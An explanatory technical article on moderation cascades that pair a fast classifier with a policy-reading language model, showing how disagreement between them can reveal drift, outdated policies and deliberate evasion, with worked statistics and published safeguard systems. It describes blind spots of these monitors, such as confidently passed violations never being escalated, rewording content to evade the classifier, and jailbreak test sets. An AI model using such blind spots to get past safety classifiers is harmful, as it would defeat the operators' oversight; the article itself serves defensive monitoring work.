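# Using Disagreement Between Fast Moderation Classifiers and Large Policy-Reading Models to Detect Drift and Evasion

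## How two-stage moderation works and what can go wrong with it

Content moderation means deciding whether a piece of content breaks a service's rules. Social platforms moderate posts and messages, and companies that run AI chatbots moderate both what users ask and what the chatbot replies. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content *C* violates a policy *P*. A large language model can make that estimate directly by reading the written policy together with the content. But each estimate takes time and computing power, and a busy service handles millions of items a day. Many operators therefore use two models. The fast classifier, which needs little computing power, scores every item. The large model, a language model that needs much more, judges only the items the fast classifier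 passes on. Engineers call the pair a cascade.

In a cascade, the large model may handle only a few per cent of the traffic, and the operator learns little about the rest. The operator can send the large model a random sample of the traffic that the fast classifier let through and count how often the two models disagree. A rise in that count may mean that the traffic has changed, that people have learned to word content to evade the fast classifier, or that the fast classifier no longer matches the policy. How much the count can show depends on how the work is divided between the two models.

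### One message through the cascade

Suppose a gaming forum forbids members from selling cheating software but allows them to discuss it. A member posts "Aim assistance, undetected since March, price on request." The fast classifier estimates how likely the post is to break the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives it a score of 0.37. Because this is above the operator's threshold of 0.20, the system sends the post to the large model, a step called escalation. Another member asks for tips on aiming practice. That post scores 0.02, so it becomes part of the cleared traffic, which appears on the forum with no further check.

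The large model receives the escalated post together with the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model built for this job that anyone can download and run with their own policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable content, and a few short examples close to the line. Early testing suggested that a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments) works best. The model reasons through the rules and returns its answer in the format the operator requests, such as a verdict, the number of the broken rule and a sentence of justification. On the forum, the large model finds that the post offers a cheat for sale and cites the rule, and the system removes the post.

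"Large" is relative here. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model that accepts a custom written policy and has only about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. The difference in running cost between the two models matters more to a cascade than the size of either.

The two possible mistakes at the threshold have unequal consequences. A harmless post that scores above it leads to one unnecessary call to the large model, which the post's author may never notice, while a violating post that scores below it reaches readers. Operators therefore have reason to set the threshold low and use the large model to clear the false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed this reasoning for Anthropic's cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, choosing a threshold at which the fast classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming,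 in which testers deliberately attack a system.

A low threshold costs money, and the amount is easy to work out. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use this formula:

total cost = cost of the fast classifier + *f* × cost of the large model

Here *f* is the share of harmless items that the system escalates; harmful items are too rare to affect the total cost. In an early version of Anthropic's cascade, the fast classifier cost about a third as much as the large model and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as running the large model on everything. The fast classifier accounts for roughly 77% of the cascade's cost, the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

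Escalating more prompts can also improve decisions. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a text classifier of 147 million parameters with a guard model of 8 billion. In this design, a higher confidence threshold escalates more prompts, not fewer. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of prompts that reached the larger model from 43% to 62%, and the cascade's score on the prompts of a public benchmark rose from 77.4 to 81.1. These benchmark results don't indicate what share of prompts a live service would escalate.

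### What happens when the policy changes

Suppose the forum adds a rule against "boosting", which means playing on someone else's account for money to raise its rank. An editor adds a paragraph to the policy, and the large model applies it from the next call onward because the policy is part of its input. OpenAI reports that it can update policies in production this way faster than it could retrain a classifier.

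The fast classifier never receives the policy itself. Developers traditionally train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under some policy, and it infers the boundary from similarities among them. Distillation follows the same pattern, except that the labels come from a larger model. The small model, called the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the larger one, called the teacher. Those outputs may be yes-or-no verdicts or probabilities, known as soft labels.

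The large model computes a function *f*(*C*, *P*) of the content and the policy. Training fits the student to a function *s*(*C*) that approximates *f*(*C*, *P*₀), where *P*₀ is the policy in force when the large model produced the training labels. Because *s* does not take *P* as an input, editing the policy from *P*₀ to *P*₁ changes the large model's answers immediately but does not change the student's scores. To update those scores, the operator has to collect new labels under *P*₁ and retrain the student.

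On the forum, offers of boosting were allowed when the teacher labelled the training data, so the fast classifier scores them around 0.04 and clears them. The large model would apply the new rule correctly, but these posts do not reach it. Until someone retrains the fast classifier or lowers the threshold a long way, the rule affects only posts that cross the threshold for some other reason.

The large model is not always the better judge. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger version of the model an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation test set from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, with recall, the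 share of violations that the model flags. With scores near 80%, the model could introduce many errors into an audit that relies on its verdicts.

### Two deployed cascades

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart to gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, and Safety Reasoner then reviews the content they flag. Even with this filter, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

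OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the same arrangement for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns one of these areas. If it does, the large model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Because the two models check different things, a disagreement between them is not always an error. The system is working as designed when the fast classifier escalates a harmless question about viruses and the large model approves it. But if the fast classifier clears a dangerous response as off-topic, the system has failed, even though that classifier checks only the topic.

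On a deliberately hard test set, this cascade as a whole caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. These figures do not separate violations that the fast classifier failed to escalate from those that the large model wrongly approved, and the test set was too hard for them to estimate performance on everyday traffic. OpenAI kept the two-tier design, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

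Anthropic's cascade guards its Claude chatbots, chiefly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its fast classifier is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of Claude's activations (its internal numerical states). Claude computes these anyway while it writes a reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score gives the probe's score 55% of the weight and the classifier's 45%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

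Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which the verdicts do not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the full system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were therefore marked for refusal, as expected with a low threshold.

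Unlike the forum's cascade, this one uses its written policy, the "constitution", to guide the generation of synthetic examples on which the second classifier is trained. The paper does not describe that classifier as reading the constitution when it judges an exchange. After an edit to the rules, both models would need retraining, and until then a comparison between them would involve two models that reflect the old policy. The probe is also distilled, but from a third model. In the main probe experiments, the soft labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

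The 5.5% and 0.05% describe one model in one month, and Anthropic has changed its settings since. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system hands a query to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a wider safety margin on cybersecurity, with fewer false positives than Claude Fable 5 had at launch but more frequent triggering than on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, but a session can contain many queries, so this figure can't replace the 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026), a survey of industry practice, was still citing the 0.05% in November 2026. It also reports that Google's probe passes about 8%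 of traffic to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. A range of 5% to 10% is thus a fair estimate of how much traffic these systems escalate, though it is not a current measurement of any of them.

### Shift, evasion and decay

A miss is an item in the cleared traffic that violates the policy, and the miss rate is the share of cleared items that are misses. The miss rate of a cascade that performed well on its first day can rise in several ways.

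Distribution shift is a change in the mix or nature of the traffic since the fast classifier was trained. It can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a new game comes out, and within a week half of a forum's posts use names and slang that appear nowhere in the training data. A change in input length alone can be enough. According to *Exstill*, the hardest part of building Google's cascade was the move from short inputs to long ones.

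In evasion, someone deliberately crafts a violating item so that the fast classifier passes it. The forum's cheat seller, for example, notices that posts with prices disappear and rewrites the offer as a thank-you note to a "coach", with contact details at the end. Such posts may be a tiny fraction of traffic, and their author can keep adjusting them until one gets through.

Classifier decay is the growing mismatch between a distilled classifier and its current traffic, policy, teacher or input features. The boosting rule is an example of a policy mismatch, which arises even if members keep posting exactly as before. Real policies change in this way too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the safeguards now permit users to search source code for vulnerabilities but still block the same search in compiled programs. A classifier trained under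 the earlier rule would keep flagging the permitted searches. The large model can correct these false alarms because they reach it, whereas the mismatch from the boosting rule produces misses.

The input features can also change. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each chatbot model because activation patterns differ between models. A probe reused unchanged on a new model would apply its old weights to activations that no longer mean the same thing. The fast classifier can also fall out of step with its teacher, the large model, when an operator upgrades the teacher and the new version judges borderline posts differently.

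These categories overlap. Distribution shift is a change in the traffic, and it is one possible cause of decay, which is a decline in how well the classifier does its current job. Telling them apart is still useful because they need different repairs. A new game calls for fresh training data, a new rule calls for new labels, and deliberate evasion calls for a search for related attacks.

### Deciding cases and measuring the system

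The large model can serve two purposes in a cascade, escalation and auditing. In escalation, the large model decides what happens to an item when the fast classifier's score shows that it needs a closer look. Auditing measures the system. The operator sends the large model a random sample, drawn with known probabilities, and uses the verdicts to estimate properties of all the traffic sampled. The operator can also remove any audited post that breaks the rules, but that isn't the purpose of the audit.

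Escalated items cannot replace an audit sample, since they reached the large model because they looked suspicious. If the large model upholds 3% of the forum's escalations, that rate does not show the share of violations among posts that scored 0.02. Estimating that share requires a sample of the cleared posts.

Suppose, for all the arithmetic that follows, a messaging platform with these daily figures. They are illustrative and describe no real service.

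| Daily quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000,000 |
| Escalated to the large model | 500,000 |
| Cleared by the fast classifier | 9,500,000 |
| Miss rate in cleared traffic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misses | 950 |
| Cleared messages in the audit sample | 20,000 |

The escalated share of 5% is close to Anthropic's 5.5%. The miss rate is an assumption, though rates of this order do occur in moderation. For example, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. That figure covers the model's outputs before any cascade has filtered them, so it gives only a sense of scale.

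To check every message, the platform would have to run its large model 20 times as often as it does now. The audit adds only 4% to the large model's workload, but it covers only about one cleared message in 475, so on an average day it includes two of the 950 misses.

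## What a disagreement between the two models says about error

The fast classifier has already passed every message in the messaging platform's daily audit sample, so each message the large model flags is a disagreement. The operator can count disagreements as soon as the large model's verdicts come back. The miss rate is harder to measure because it depends on which verdicts are correct, and nobody has checked that. Some algebra relates the miss rate to the number of disagreements.

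### The identity and its bounds

If each message has one correct verdict, violating or harmless, and both models must choose between those two, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because only one wrong answer is available.

Let *F* be the share of messages on which the fast classifier is wrong, *L* the share on which the large model is wrong, and *B* the share on which both are wrong. The fast classifier is then wrong alone on *F* − *B* of the messages, and the large model is wrong alone on *L* − *B*. The disagreement rate *D* is the sum of the two:

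*D* = *F* + *L* − 2*B*

Shared errors raise both models' error rates but don't change how often the models disagree. If each model is wrong on 5% of messages, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% of messages, if they make all the same errors, to 10%, if their errors never overlap. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, start from the same observation that two models with equal error rates can disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate.

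The identity holds only for yes-or-no verdicts. If one model labels a scam "spam" and the other labels it "harassment", they disagree even though both are wrong. An operator who enforces several rules can still use the identity by comparing verdicts one rule at a time.

*B* is unknown, but it cannot be negative and cannot exceed either error rate. If the operator knows the large model's error, these limits confine the fast classifier's error to a range:

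|*D* − *L*| ≤ *F* ≤ *D* + *L*

If the two models disagree on 3% of messages and the large model is wrong on 2%, the fast classifier is wrong on between 1% and 5%. The figure is 5% if the fast classifier repeats all of the large model's mistakes.

By the same arithmetic, two models' accuracies set upper and lower limits on how often they agree. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Two models can therefore agree often simply because both are fairly accurate, even if neither learned anything from the other.

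### Why most disagreements are false alarms

The fast classifier's verdict on cleared traffic is always "harmless", so its error rate there is the miss rate, which is 1 in 10,000 on the platform. Suppose the large model catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages (its false positive rate). The expected results for one day's audit sample are as follows.

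| | Large model flags | Large model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless messages | 20.0 | 19,978.0 | 19,998 |
| Total | 21.8 | 19,978.2 | 20,000 |

The audit produces about 22 disagreements, of which about 2 are real misses. A large model that is right 99.9% of the time is therefore wrong in about 11 out of 12 disagreements. Harmless messages outnumber violating ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on them produces more false positives than there are violations. For half of the disagreements to be real misses, the large model's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

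Published judges are often far from that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. The model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, the platform's audit would produce about 640 false alarms and the same two misses. Most cleared messages are much easier to judge than those pairs, so a moderation model should do better, but the operator has to measure how much better.

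The bounds derived above are too wide to help much at such low rates. The large model's overall error on cleared messages is 0.101% and the disagreement rate is 0.109%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.008% to 0.21%. Across 9.5 million cleared messages, that is between 760 and about 20,000 misses a day, compared with an actual figure of 950.

### Correcting for the large model's mistakes

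The operator can narrow the range by splitting the large model's error into its two kinds. The large model flags a cleared message either because it has caught a miss or because it has raised a false alarm:

disagreement rate = sensitivity × miss rate + false positive rate × (1 − miss rate)

Solving for the miss rate gives

miss rate = (disagreement rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

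This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges. With the platform's expected figures, the estimator gives (0.00109 − 0.00100) / (0.900 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate.

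Problems arise when the operator assumes the wrong false positive rate. Every row below has the same disagreement rate, and only the assumptions about the large model differ.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 950 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −107 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 2,007 |
| 0.10% | 80% | 1,069 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimate from 950 misses to a negative number. That error amounts to two messages in a sample of 20,000, and the sample contains only two misses. An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity changes the estimate by about an eighth.

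The formula gives a negative result whenever the measured rate is below the assumed false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical screening. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces such results with zero. That is reasonable for a reported percentage, but on this platform the dashboard would show no misses on a day that had 950.

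Checking for a small denominator, a common check on the estimator, would not catch the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when a judge barely distinguishes violations from harmless items. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.899, but the correction is still unstable because its numerator is the difference between two nearly equal rates.

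Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough requires a large number of labelled messages. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and the false positive rate from a calibration set, which consists of items with known correct labels. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.10% to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the platform would need about 400,000 correctly labelled harmless messages. These messages would also have to resemble cleared traffic, because the rate on difficult benchmark items may be many times higher.

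Pinterest has faced this choice in production. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that samples viewed content every day and has a large model label it against a written policy. They explain the Rogan–Gladen correction but prefer to keep it out of the main metric and monitor the model's sensitivity and false positive rate instead. To do this, Pinterest sends a random subsample to human reviewers and periodically retests the model on items that policy experts have labelled. Its samples cover everything users view, including content that a cascade would escalate. Violations should be rarer in cleared messages, so the correction would be even more fragile in an audit of them.

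A judge that flags too little causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions. The model caught roughly a fifth of the known types of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. Scaling up a count of zero to account for missed failures still gives zero. So when an audit finds no disagreements, the messages may be clean, or the large model may be unable to recognise the violations in them.

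### What human reviewers add

Adjudication, in which trained reviewers decide which model was right, avoids the need to know the false positive rate. Reviewers read the day's 22 disagreements, discard the 20 false alarms and keep the 2 real misses. Estimating the miss rate now takes only one property of the large model:

miss rate = confirmed misses / (messages audited × sensitivity)

With an expected 1.8 confirmed misses, this gives 1.8 / (20,000 × 0.9), or 1 in 10,000 again. A reviewer can read 22 messages in perhaps half an hour, but reading the full sample would require a team.

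The method still depends on careful reviewers. If they wrongly upheld 5% of the false alarms, they would add one false miss to the 1.8 real ones and inflate the estimate by more than half. A second independent reading of every upheld disagreement guards against this and takes little work, because there are so few of them.

Adjudicating disagreements leaves out the violations that both models passed. On the platform, these make up a tenth of all misses, or 95 a day. They are scattered among messages on which the models agree, at a rate of about one in 100,000, and no reviewer sees them. Unless the confirmed count is divided by the large model's sensitivity, it is only a lower limit, 855 misses a day instead of 950. If that sensitivity were 20%, close to the figure in *Catching One in Five*, the same procedure would confirm only 190 of the 950.

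The disagreements themselves can't reveal the sensitivity, since every violation among them is one that the large model caught. Reviewers would have to look at some of the agreements too. A method called prediction-powered inference does this: people label a random part of the sample, and the large model's verdicts on the rest reduce the statistical noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a version of it that amounts to

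estimate = violation rate in the labelled part + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the labelled part)

where the analyst picks the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Because the people's labels anchor the result, it doesn't depend on a separately measured false positive rate. But if reviewers labelled 1,000 of the platform's audited messages at random, they would find no violations on nine days out of ten. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, random labelling alone takes a very long time to measure what both models overlook.

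### When the policy allows both verdicts

The identity assumes that every message has one correct verdict, but a written policy doesn't always supply one. Suppose a forum member offers, for a fee, to join weaker players from a separate account and win their matches for them. The boosting rule mentions only play on someone else's account, so its wording permits the offer, although its purpose arguably does not. If the fast classifier passes the post and the large model flags it, neither has clearly made an error. Adding a sentence to the policy would settle whether such offers are allowed, which retraining won't do.

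Reddit has data on how common such cases may be. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) examined more than 193,000 moderation decisions that a model had made offline. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audited each proposed decision using the content and the rules, rather than moderating the content afresh. It had to cite a rule, say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and then grade the proposed one as clearly supported, plausibly supported or indefensible.

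In a sample weighted towards contested cases, the moderating model and Reddit's human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor found the model's decision indefensible in 1,311 of these cases (19.4%). In the other 80.6%, the written rules supported the model. Sometimes they also supported the human decision, and sometimes the moderator had applied an unwritten community norm. Because the 80.6% includes both kinds of case, it doesn't measure ambiguity. The auditor judged that the rules could have supported either outcome in 24.9% of all decisions in this sample, and in 18.3% in a sample representative of ordinary traffic.

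The 80.6% may make the model look better than it is. The same percentage appears in the paper as the share of defensible false negatives, which are posts that the model approved and the moderators removed. As O'Herlihy and Català explain, a removal needs a specific rule behind it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation, so approvals are easier to defend. An audit of cleared traffic has the same bias, because the fast classifier approved everything in it. The study's auditor was also a language model. People checked its grading on only 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with its ratings at 0.66, which is good but far from enough to treat the two as interchangeable. Since the study compared a model with human moderators, its percentages may not carry over to disagreements between a fast classifier and a large model.

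The most useful experiment in the paper holds the decisions fixed and changes the rules. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times:

| Rule text given to the auditor | Decisions that could have gone either way |
|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% |

The share of defensible decisions rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%. More detailed rules mostly turned debatable decisions into clear ones, and short descriptions accounted for most of this effect. An operator who sees many disagreements under one rule may therefore save effort by rewriting the rule before retraining anything.

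Reviewers need a way to report ambiguous messages. If the form offers only "fast classifier right" and "large model right", each one is recorded as an error by one model or the other, depending on the reviewer. *The Gray Area* (2026), which analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, notes that unclear rules and content can lead moderators to disagree legitimately. A third option, "the policy permits either", combined with two independent readings, would separate ambiguous messages from model errors.

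Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is sound either. In about 6% of the Reddit decisions, the model and the moderator agreed, but the auditor could find no rule to support the decision.

### Disagreement in a newly distilled classifier

Some disagreement exists from the day an operator deploys a distilled classifier. Stanton and colleagues found that a student trained to match its teacher usually doesn't become a near-perfect copy, even with many examples.

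One of their tests used film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. The teacher was wrong on 20.6% of the reviews and the student on 19.6%, and they disagreed on 13.5%. Because the verdicts are binary, the identity applies, and it implies that both models were wrong on about 13.4% of the reviews, only the teacher on about 7.3%, and only the student on about 6.3%. An operator who treated every disagreement as a student error would have been wrong about slightly more than half of them, and would have missed the two thirds of the student's errors that the teacher shared.

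The gap arose mainly because training failed to find the right solution even where one existed. The student's size does not explain it, since student and teacher had the same architecture in this test. In image experiments, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. More training data helped somewhat. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it exactly by arriving at the same weights. When Stanton and colleagues started such a student from random weights, it agreed with the teacher on less than 85% of its training images, even after 5,000 passes through the data. When they started it close enough to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to almost 100%.

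A student model can closely copy its teacher on easy tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, where agreement exceeded 99%. Agreement also improved when the teacher was an average of several models, reaching 90.8% on the film reviews with five teachers. Later work supports the general finding. In the experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely small language models matched their teachers on reasoning tasks and how well they performed.

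None of these experiments involved moderation. Cleared traffic consists mostly of easy messages, so a moderation classifier should disagree with its teacher on far fewer than 13.5% of them. The operator has to measure the initial disagreement rate on live cleared traffic soon after deployment and then watch for changes.

Comparing against a baseline has a further advantage. If the large model's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same between two periods, subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

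change in disagreement rate = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × change in miss rate

The false positive rate that ruined the Rogan–Gladen estimate matters very little here, as long as it stays constant. An operator who believes it is 0.11% when it is 0.10% will still get the change almost exactly right. But if an update to the large model raises the rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the calculation will show about 1,060 additional misses a day that don't exist. Even with a stable large model, small changes are hard to see. If the platform's miss rate doubled, the expected number of daily disagreements would rise only from 21.8 to 23.6.

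### Theorems that link disagreement to error

Machine-learning researchers have proved or observed closer links between disagreement and error, some of which need no labels. If these links held for a cascade, the operator could skip most of the work described above. However, they all depend on assumptions about how the two models were produced.

#### Two runs of the same training

Jiang and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting weights. The two copies disagreed on new images about as often as either one was wrong. For one type of network, average error was 33.7% and average disagreement was 30.7%.

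They also proved that the disagreement rate between two copies should match the error rate of one copy when the copies' votes are calibrated. If a very large number of trained copies vote on each message, two copies picked at random disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) on a message that a share *q* of the copies call violating. The votes are calibrated if a share *q* of all such messages really are violations. A random copy wrongly passes a violating message with probability 1 − *q* and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability *q*, so its error rate on these messages is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is also 2*q*(1 − *q*). The two rates are equal for every *q* and therefore for the traffic as a whole. In terms of the identity, exactly half of each copy's errors are shared.

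The method's weak point is calibration. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more, which is when an operator would most want to rely on the method. Jiang and colleagues accept that this circularity limits the method when nobody knows in advance whether calibration holds.

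A fast classifier and its teacher don't meet the assumptions, because they are different models with different training and one learned from the other's answers. In the film-review experiment, disagreement was 13.5% and the student's error was 19.6%, so disagreement would have understated the error by almost a third. The operator could instead train two copies of the fast classifier and compare them, but this would miss errors that both copies make. After the forum banned boosting, for example, both would have kept passing offers of boosting.

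#### Many models on old and new data

In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues compared hundreds of neural networks on familiar data and on data that had shifted. For many kinds of shift, a network's accuracy on the new data is a linear function of its accuracy on the old data, once both are on a suitable scale. They found that agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can fit the line using agreement, then use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the old data.

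The method requires labelled old data, at least three models and a shift for which the linear pattern holds. The analyst can check the pattern from agreement alone, which is an advantage over rival methods. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and it failed for tissue images from different hospitals and for wildlife photographs from different camera locations, where the predictions were off by about five percentage points.

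The models' errors also have to be different enough. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined networks that start from one large pretrained model and receive only light further training, as many text classifiers do. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training data kept agreeing on new data even as their accuracy fell. Giving each copy a different random final layer restored the link between agreement and accuracy, including on text classification. Distillation tends to make errors more alike, because it trains the student to match the teacher's answers. An operator could instead train a set of varied fast classifiers, but the estimates would still be imprecise. Even where the method works well, its typical error is around one percentage point, a hundred times the platform's miss rate.

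#### A second model trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on error instead of an estimate. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two models as their disagreement rate on new data minus their disagreement rate on old data. If one of the "models" were the truth itself, this quantity would be exactly the rise in the other's error. Since nobody has the truth for the new data, they train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the first as much as possible on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. They then assume that the truth is no more hostile to the classifier than this critic:

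error on new data ≤ error on old data + critic's discrepancy + a margin for sampling error

On eleven sets of image benchmarks with ordinarily trained classifiers, the true error stayed within the limit in 99% to 100% of cases, depending on the version. Figures from four earlier methods covered the true error in 12% to 30% of cases.

The bound depends on finding the critic with the largest discrepancy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training objective used in this search can miss that critic even with unlimited data, which may make the bound too low. Their replacement objective found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the settings they tested.

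The large model in a cascade can't serve as the critic. It is meant to give the right verdict and may well agree with the fast classifier on violations that both miss, whereas a critic is meant to disagree wherever it can. The operator could train a real critic alongside the cascade, but the margin for sampling error would be far too wide. With 20,000 old and 20,000 new messages and 99% confidence, the margin is 2.4 percentage points, or 240 times the miss rate.

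Rule changes and deliberate evasion, two of the platform's main worries, also violate the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the correct label for a given message stays the same, so it doesn't cover a new rule such as the boosting ban. Rosenfeld and Garg justify their central assumption by noting that nobody chooses the new data or its true labels to defeat the classifier, but the cheat seller who rewrites an advertisement until it gets through is choosing the data to do that.

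## Why confident passes never reach the large model

Escalated messages can't replace an audit sample, because the fast classifier selects them and leaves out the violations it misjudged most badly. Those violations are among its confident passes, messages that score so far below the escalation threshold that a small change to the threshold wouldn't escalate them.

### A new scam that leaves the escalated messages looking normal

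Suppose a new kind of scam brings 1,000 violating messages a day, and the fast classifier confidently passes 720 of them, which then reach their recipients. At most 280 can join the 500,000 escalated messages, an increase of 0.056%.

The large model's verdicts change little as well. If it normally upholds 5,000 escalations and approves the other 495,000, the two models disagree on 99.00% of escalated messages. When the large model also upholds the 280 scams, the rate falls to 98.94%, because each upheld escalation counts as an agreement. An operator who used this rate as a warning sign would therefore see a slight improvement.

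The 280 extra upheld verdicts raise the daily total by 5.6%, so a careful operator might notice them. But the operator can't infer the other 720 scams from them, because the escalated messages and their verdicts would be exactly the same whether the cleared traffic contained none of these scams or 100,000. No calculation based only on escalated messages can tell these cases apart, however many days of data it uses.

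Extrapolation is more reasonable close to the threshold. If the share of upheld escalations falls steadily as scores drop from 0.60 to 0.20, the share at 0.19 is probably slightly lower. But extending the trend to 0.02 assumes that a low score is as reliable for a new scam as for the messages the classifier learned from, which is not true of confident misses.

Operators learn of some errors without an audit. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost note in *Beat the Machine* that cardholders eventually report credit-card fraud, but when a classifier passes a web page containing hate speech, the classifier's operator may never find out. User reports alert a moderation service to some of its errors, but people who trade banned goods with each other have little reason to report the trade.

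### What GuardChain passed without a second check

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GuardChain, a cascade that screens prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to give answers its developers want it to refuse. A filter first blocks prompts that match fixed text patterns. The fast classifier, an ensemble of decision trees called LightGBM, then scores the remaining prompts from the frequencies of words and character sequences. GuardChain passes prompts that score below 0.35 and blocks those above 0.65 without running Mamba, a neural network with about 130 million parameters. Only prompts with scores between those thresholds go to Mamba. Since Mamba does not read a written policy, the experiment is evidence about escalation by score and not about policy-reading models.

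The prompts came from nine public collections, which Majhi and colleagues used to set up three test regimes:

- Familiar attacks: they mixed all nine collections and split the mixture at random into training and test data.
- Disguised attacks: they altered the text of the same prompts to make the attacks harder to recognise.
- Unfamiliar attacks: they trained the fast classifier on four collections and tested it on the other five, whose attacks differ in phrasing and structure. This test set contains 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts.

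They scored the results by F1, the combined measure of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

| Test regime | F1 without Mamba | F1 with Mamba | F1 of Mamba alone | Share of prompts reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
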